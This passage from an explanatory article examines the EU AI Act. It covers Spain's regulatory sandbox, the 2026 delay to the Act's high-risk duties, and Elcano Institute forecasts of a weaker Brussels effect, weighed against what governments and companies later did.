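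The sums are now much larger. In the mid-2026 report *Hacia una gobernanza global de la inteligencia artificial de propósito general*, Bedia, Arnal and Rigau cite an estimate that the seven most valuable technology companies will invest more than $820 billion in AI infrastructure during 2026. The EU's plan for five AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, has €20 billion. This spending is on buildings and chips, mostly by established companies, so it does not show whether Europe's 5% share of venture capital has changed since 2023. It suggests, however, that a shortage of capital matters even more now.

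### The Spanish sandbox

In their paper, the three trade associations put much of their hope in regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test their systems against the rules under official supervision. The sandboxes were meant to let companies, especially new ones, learn how to meet their obligations without having to stop developing. The associations held up Spain as the example for other member states, writing in September 2023 that it had already created a voluntary process and built trust among participants.

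That praise came more than a year before the sandbox's first call for participants, which followed a resolution of 20 December 2024 by SEDIA, Spain's secretariat of state for digitalisation and AI. On 3 April 2025 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025) provisionally selected 12 high-risk systems, and work began that month. When the sandbox closed on 12 June 2026, 11 systems had completed it.

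The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) says that the sandbox attracted 44 applications and ran in three phases. Participants first received training and advice on their obligations, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally checked them against the Act. They included Airbus Operations, the neurotechnology company Bit&Brain and the health companies Tucuvi Care and Made of Genes, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025). Expert advisers appointed by SEDIA helped them. AESIA, the data protection agency, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency also took part, which gave future supervisors some practice.

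Participants worked on human oversight and on documentation, such as records of risks and data sources. They also tested technical performance, including robustness, error rates and demographic bias. The main product was 16 non-binding guides, which AESIA (2025) published in December 2025 for other companies to use. The introductory guide, *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA*, describes its advice as practical recommendations until the EU approves harmonised standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to show they comply.

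At the closing ceremony, the secretary of state, María González Veracruz, said that "regulation is not a brake on innovation". The sandbox is weak evidence for this, because it shows only that a small group of volunteer companies with free expert help could adapt their systems to the high-risk requirements. The ministry's account omits how much time or money the work took and what a company would have to spend without the help. It also can't show how many products companies never started because of the rules, the harm critics worry about most.

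The guides may be more useful than the 11 systems, because any company can use them. They appeared less than eight months before the high-risk duties were originally due, which would have left little time for a small firm starting from scratch. The government's AI bill would let supervisory authorities set up more sandboxes in their own sectors, and AESIA plans new calls for participants under the bill.

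### Arnal's later argument

Bedia, Arnal and Rigau wrote their report for the Fundación Pablo Iglesias, not for Elcano. The foundation is linked to Spain's governing Socialist party, and the Spanish foreign ministry subsidised the report. But Arnal is still a researcher at Elcano, and the economic chapter draws partly on a paper about the generative AI value chain that she published there in September 2025.

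Bedia and colleagues argue that less digital regulation will not produce more innovation as long as European competition authorities lack the tools to deal with concentrated AI markets. They divide the industry into infrastructure, data, models and applications, and note that the same few companies are active in several of these. Nvidia has about 90% of the market for designing AI chips, and three American companies have close to 70% of the world cloud computing market. If a European start-up trained its model on a public supercomputer but had to sell it through one of those clouds, the cloud's owner would keep much of the control, even with fewer rules. The three authors want competition authorities to intervene earlier, and want public computing power and open models that smaller companies can build on.

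This is a good argument against relying on deregulation alone, but it doesn't show that regulation is harmless. Market concentration and compliance costs can hold a company back at the same time, and they can reinforce each other. Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size, so it is a greater burden for a start-up than for Microsoft. Ortega had made a similar point in 2021.

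The report itself contains an example of rules hindering innovation. Its authors think Europe's best chance lies in specialised models trained on European health records and industrial data. Yet they acknowledge that the overlap between the AI Act, the data protection law and several other data laws creates administrative burdens that make those data harder to use. Arnal, who in 2023 rejected the idea of a general conflict between regulation and innovation, therefore co-wrote an account of a specific one in 2026. The 2026 account is more useful to a legislator because it identifies a problem to fix.

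### The delay agreed in 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The deal reached in May 2026 delayed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Member states also have an extra year, until August 2027, to set up at least one national sandbox each. The deal kept the high-risk duties and added new prohibitions, so it mainly changed the timetable.

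According to Bedia and colleagues, the delay gives industry more time to adopt the harmonised standards. Without those standards, companies would have had to meet requirements such as accuracy and data quality with little agreed detail on how. This supports the trade associations' concern that the rules would be burdensome to implement.

The high-risk duties have never applied, so their delay doesn't show whether they would have held back innovation. Companies may have postponed products while they waited to see what the rules would require, and a longer wait could prolong that. Bedia, Arnal and Rigau criticised the postponement, which they thought made the Commission look hesitant and without a strategy of its own. It also penalised companies that had prepared on time, since they had already paid for compliance and their competitors now had another 16 months to comply.

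## Why did Elcano expect a weaker Brussels effect?

In October 2023, Judith Arnal and Raquel Jorge Ricart predicted in a paper for the Real Instituto Elcano that the AI Act would have less influence abroad than earlier EU laws, mainly because other governments were taking their own approaches. This influence is usually called the Brussels effect, in which companies and governments outside the EU adopt its rules although the EU doesn't force them to. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, set out the idea in a 2012 article, *The Brussels Effect*, which argued that markets, other states and international institutions could do little to limit this influence.

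### How the effect works

The effect has a de facto form, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, and a de jure form, in which foreign governments pass similar laws. In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gave five conditions for it, all of which must hold:

1. **A large market.** Few global companies can afford to give up European consumers.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** The EU has institutions that can write and enforce detailed rules.
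3. **The will to set strict rules.** A company that wants one global standard has to pick the strictest.
4. **Inelastic targets.** Investors can move capital away from heavy regulation, but consumers stay where they are, and anyone selling to them must follow local rules.
5. **Non-divisibility.** Companies find it better to have one product or policy everywhere than to split them by region.

Bradford thought the last condition explained the most. Sometimes the law prevents companies from treating markets separately, since two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes there are technical obstacles, or two versions cost more than one. Some companies also don't want customers elsewhere to learn that Europeans get better protection.

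A company's choice depends on how three amounts compare: what it would lose by applying EU rules in the rest of the world (L), the cost of keeping a separate version for the EU (S), and its expected EU profit after compliance costs and possible fines (P).

- If L is smaller than S and P, the company applies EU rules everywhere. This is the de facto effect.
- If S is smaller than L and P, it makes a separate version for Europe.
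- If P is smaller than L and S, it stays out of the EU.

Suppose that applying EU rules everywhere would cost a company €5 million (L), and offering a separate version of its product in Europe would cost €20 million (S). The company will apply EU rules everywhere, provided it expects to earn more than €5 million in Europe. If its engineers can instead switch a feature on or off by country for €1 million, it will split the product.

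Data protection is the standard example of both forms. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, notes that Apple and Google adopted the standards of the EU's data protection law worldwide, and that the law inspired legislation in California and Brazil. The adequacy decisions that Arnal and Jorge Ricart cited give governments an extra reason to copy EU law, since they let personal data flow freely from Europe. But the decision for the United States covers only companies that join a special framework, so adequacy does not always mean that a country has adopted European rules.

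Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act has no adequacy decisions. A foreign company must meet the Act's requirements in Europe regardless of the law in its home country, so its government gains less by copying the Act. Arnal and Jorge Ricart did not mention this difference, which would have supported their forecast.

### The argument of October 2023

Arnal and Jorge Ricart began with the EU's head start over other democracies. Moving first gives other legislators a text to copy, but it is not one of Bradford's conditions for the Brussels effect. Crum argues that the early start limited the EU's ability to set the standard, because it wrote the rules before the technology had shown its full potential.

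Elcano's main evidence that the effect was already working was an April 2023 declaration in which the G7's technology ministers said that AI regulation should be risk-based. This is weak evidence, because three of the G7 countries are EU members and regulators sorted products by risk long before the AI Act. "Risk-based" also covers very different policies. López-Tarruella Martínez (2025), in *Claroscuros del “efecto Bruselas” del Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial*, finds that all jurisdictions seem to share the approach, but the EU turned it into a binding general law while the most technologically advanced countries preferred voluntary measures for particular sectors. To show that the EU caused the agreement, one would need to know what the ministers would have said without its proposal.

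Arnal and Jorge Ricart listed governments taking different approaches from the EU. China was regulating images, text and video separately, though they expected it to introduce a general law within a few years. Its rules shared some transparency duties with Western ones, but banned messages against the socialist system and allowed social scoring. India said in April 2023 that it would not regulate AI, but that September its prime minister called for a global framework for ethical AI. The United States had no federal AI law, only a list of principles from the White House and a voluntary framework from its standards institute. The United Kingdom was using a safety summit to position itself as a leader.

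This is good evidence that the de jure effect would be limited, but not much evidence of how companies would act. Bradford had explained that companies can converge on one standard even when great powers disagree, because the stricter regulator prevails. The lack of an American federal law might even help the EU, since a company in California would have no rival national standard to follow. Arnal and Jorge Ricart hardly discussed how companies would respond. They linked their forecast to a 2022 Brookings Institution article by Alex Engler, who had considered how easily companies could separate their European operations, but they did not set out his reasoning.

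They also cited Bradford's 2023 book *Digital Empires* as a sign that she now doubted her own theory, which is only partly right. The book describes an intensifying contest between American, Chinese and European models, but Crum quotes it as saying that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". Bradford expected the European model to win out over the American one among democracies.

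Arnal and Jorge Ricart also feared that agreements among small groups of countries were splitting the governance of AI and creating legal uncertainty. They saw the planned expansion of the BRICS group of emerging economies, which had AI on its agenda, and the selective guest list for the British summit as part of this trend. Yet they also urged the EU to use its Trade and Technology Council with the United States, which had only two members, to bring American rules closer to its own. Small groups can spread rules as well as fragment them, so the number of such deals is not strong evidence of fragmentation.

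Finally, they argued that gaps between countries' rules would do harm even in well-regulated places. They had three areas in mind:

- **Rights.** Countries would protect people unevenly against harmful uses of AI.
- **Trade.** Developers would face uncertainty over which data they could move across borders. India and South Africa, for example, had rejected a Japanese initiative of 2019 on data flows.
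- **Security.** States were intervening more, as with American controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

The general point is plausible, since a deepfake made in a country without rules can still reach Spain. The examples are less convincing. The chip controls arose from US-China rivalry, and a common AI law would probably not have prevented them. The dispute over data flows was mostly about privacy and control of data. On rights, the Act already covers foreign providers if their systems' output is used in the EU, although enforcing it against a company with no European office would be hard.

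### The generative AI paper, before and after the deal

Jorge Ricart returned to the subject in November 2023, in the paper on generative AI that she wrote with Pau Álvarez-Aragonés. In the English edition, they called the EU a worldwide benchmark for technology regulation. They described the Brussels effect only as an influence on other countries' laws, not on companies, and did not repeat the forecast that it would be weaker for AI. Their example of European influence was an OECD technology forum that Spain had launched with the United Kingdom and the United States, with generative AI as one of its two priorities. The forum gave Spain a voice in the debate, but it isn't evidence that anyone was adopting EU rules.

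The December deal changed almost none of this. In the Spanish edition of April 2024, Jorge Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés made the same claims about the EU as a regulator. They wrote in their summary that the EU could lead the debate on rights and security through the AI Act and through agreements with countries such as South Korea, India and Japan. But they found that those agreements hardly mentioned generative AI. The agreement with Japan referred to safe and ethical uses of AI in general, and work with the United States had produced a draft list of 65 shared terms.

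An update could have made a stronger case for European influence, because the deal included binding rules for general-purpose models. Other democracies now had a first finished text on such models to copy or reject.

### What other governments did

López-Tarruella Martínez, a professor of private international law at the University of Alicante, reviewed foreign policies as they stood around the end of 2024:

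| Jurisdiction | Approach at the end of 2024 | Compared with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Guidelines, with a bill in preparation | Voluntary |
| United Kingdom | No AI statute, policy under review | Voluntary |
| United States | Presidential order, mainly for federal agencies | No general law for companies |
| Canada | Voluntary code, with a bill in parliament since 2022 | Binding only if the bill passed |
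| Australia | Voluntary standard, with talks on binding rules for high-risk uses | Proposal strongly influenced by the Act |
| China | Binding rules on generative AI | Some European influence, but state control comes first |
| Brazil and Colombia | Bills under discussion | Binding if passed |

He concluded that the de jure effect had so far been very limited. Several governments were waiting to see how the technology developed before they passed binding rules.

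Events since then mostly support him, as well as Arnal and Jorge Ricart. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and the law Japan passed that May has no penalties. Donald Trump revoked the American order on his first day back in office, and in July 2025 he published a plan to win the AI race with China by removing regulatory barriers. Three days later China presented a plan for global AI governance through the United Nations. Mok, a research scholar at Stanford, compares the two plans in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* and finds that Europe's influence is weaker for AI than it was for online services. Mok adds a reason that Arnal and Jorge Ricart did not consider. Many countries now want their own models, trained on their own languages and cultures, and care more about building an industry than about adopting rules from abroad.

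South Korea is the main exception among large economies. Its parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, with extra duties for "high-impact" systems, and the law took effect in January 2026. It is closer to the EU's law in structure than in severity, with a maximum fine of only about €20,000. In the United States, Arnal and Jorge Ricart had noted Colorado's proposed rules for life insurers. Colorado went further in 2024 with a law on high-risk AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, but later postponed it. As with the G7 declaration, a resemblance to the AI Act does not prove that the EU was the cause.

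### What companies did

According to López-Tarruella Martínez, Bradford had two reasons to expect a de facto effect from the AI Act. First, a developer that wanted European data or customers would have to meet EU standards, and training a separate system without European data for everyone else would make little sense. Second, once the developer had paid for a reliable system in Europe, it would have no reason to build a less reliable one for other markets.

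Crum doubts this because he expects AI products to be easy to vary by country. A social network is more useful when everyone is on the same one, but an AI application is more like a plug-in that customers can swap for another. A carmaker, for example, can fit different AI systems in different countries. Crum also thinks the Act is hard to copy because it mostly prescribes procedures, such as managing risks and keeping records, and leaves the detailed standards for later. He thinks other countries may well copy its bans, which are more concrete.

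Crum proposes replacing the Brussels effect with "experimentalist governance", a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this theory, governments that face the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch each other's results and borrow what works, so the EU would learn from others as well as teach them. Crum acknowledged in August 2025 that it was too soon to test either theory against the Act's actual effects.

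His argument about splitting products is more convincing for applications than for the models they run on. He expects the AI market to be less concentrated than the market for internet platforms, but Bedia and colleagues describe a cycle in which the companies with the most computing power build better models, attract more users and spend the income on more computing power. If a few companies train each model once for the whole world, rules about training are hard to confine to Europe. For example, a developer that publishes a summary of its training data for the EU has published it for everyone. Rules about what a model may do for its users are easier to confine because the company can change the model's behaviour by country.

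Companies can also keep their products out of the EU. López-Tarruella Martínez points out that OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 without making it available in the EU, and that Apple, Google and Meta had also held back AI products there. He thinks they were avoiding the risk of large fines rather than the cost of compliance. These cases are a real problem for Bradford's first condition, but they are a weak test of the AI Act because none of its duties applied yet, the companies' complaints were about EU digital law more widely, and Google and Meta had already ended some of the delays.

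López-Tarruella Martínez also questions whether the Act is strict enough to become a global standard. Its strict rules don't apply to most AI systems, so a company that complies with the Act could still break another country's law.

More favourable evidence for the EU appeared in 2026. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article by an outside contributor, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, most commonly in the United States. This shows that the leaders of foreign companies are aware of the law. But the Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so they would have to mention it even if they followed it nowhere else. A better test would compare what the same company does in Europe and in a country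 without such rules.

### Later work at Elcano

Arnal and Jorge Ricart began a series, but the ten titles on the Real Instituto Elcano's topic page do not include a second part. Elcano may never have published one.

The closest thing to a follow-up is *DeepSeek y Trump 2.0*, which another author, García García (2025), wrote for Elcano in July 2025. He wrote that Europe's attempt to lead through regulation was losing traction because the big platforms did not want to apply the AI Act outside the EU and the United States had ended any hope of convergence. His point about the platforms fills the largest gap in the 2023 argument, its treatment of companies. He wanted the EU to strengthen its AI Office, coordinate investment and look for allies beyond the United States.

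American pressure on the EU's rules has grown since. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs conditional on further digital reforms. The Commission had already proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. In *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), the Spanish research foundation Funcas warned that a delay would weaken the Brussels effect. The concern is reasonable, because until the high-risk duties apply, other governments cannot see how they work and companies have less reason to redesign their products around them.

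Others think Europe should change its method. *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'* (Kamath and Teevan, 2025) argues that the effect is changing, not over, and that the EU should move from regulatory dominance to partnership. Mok similarly calls for a "Brussels Agenda", in which the EU would promote its values in international bodies instead of relying on the size of its market.

Arnal has moved further from the idea of influence through rules. In 2023 she and Jorge Ricart wanted countries to adopt consistent regulation. In the 2026 report, Bedia, Arnal and Rigau say that regulating from outside is not enough and that talk of a "human-centred" European model has mostly been rhetoric.
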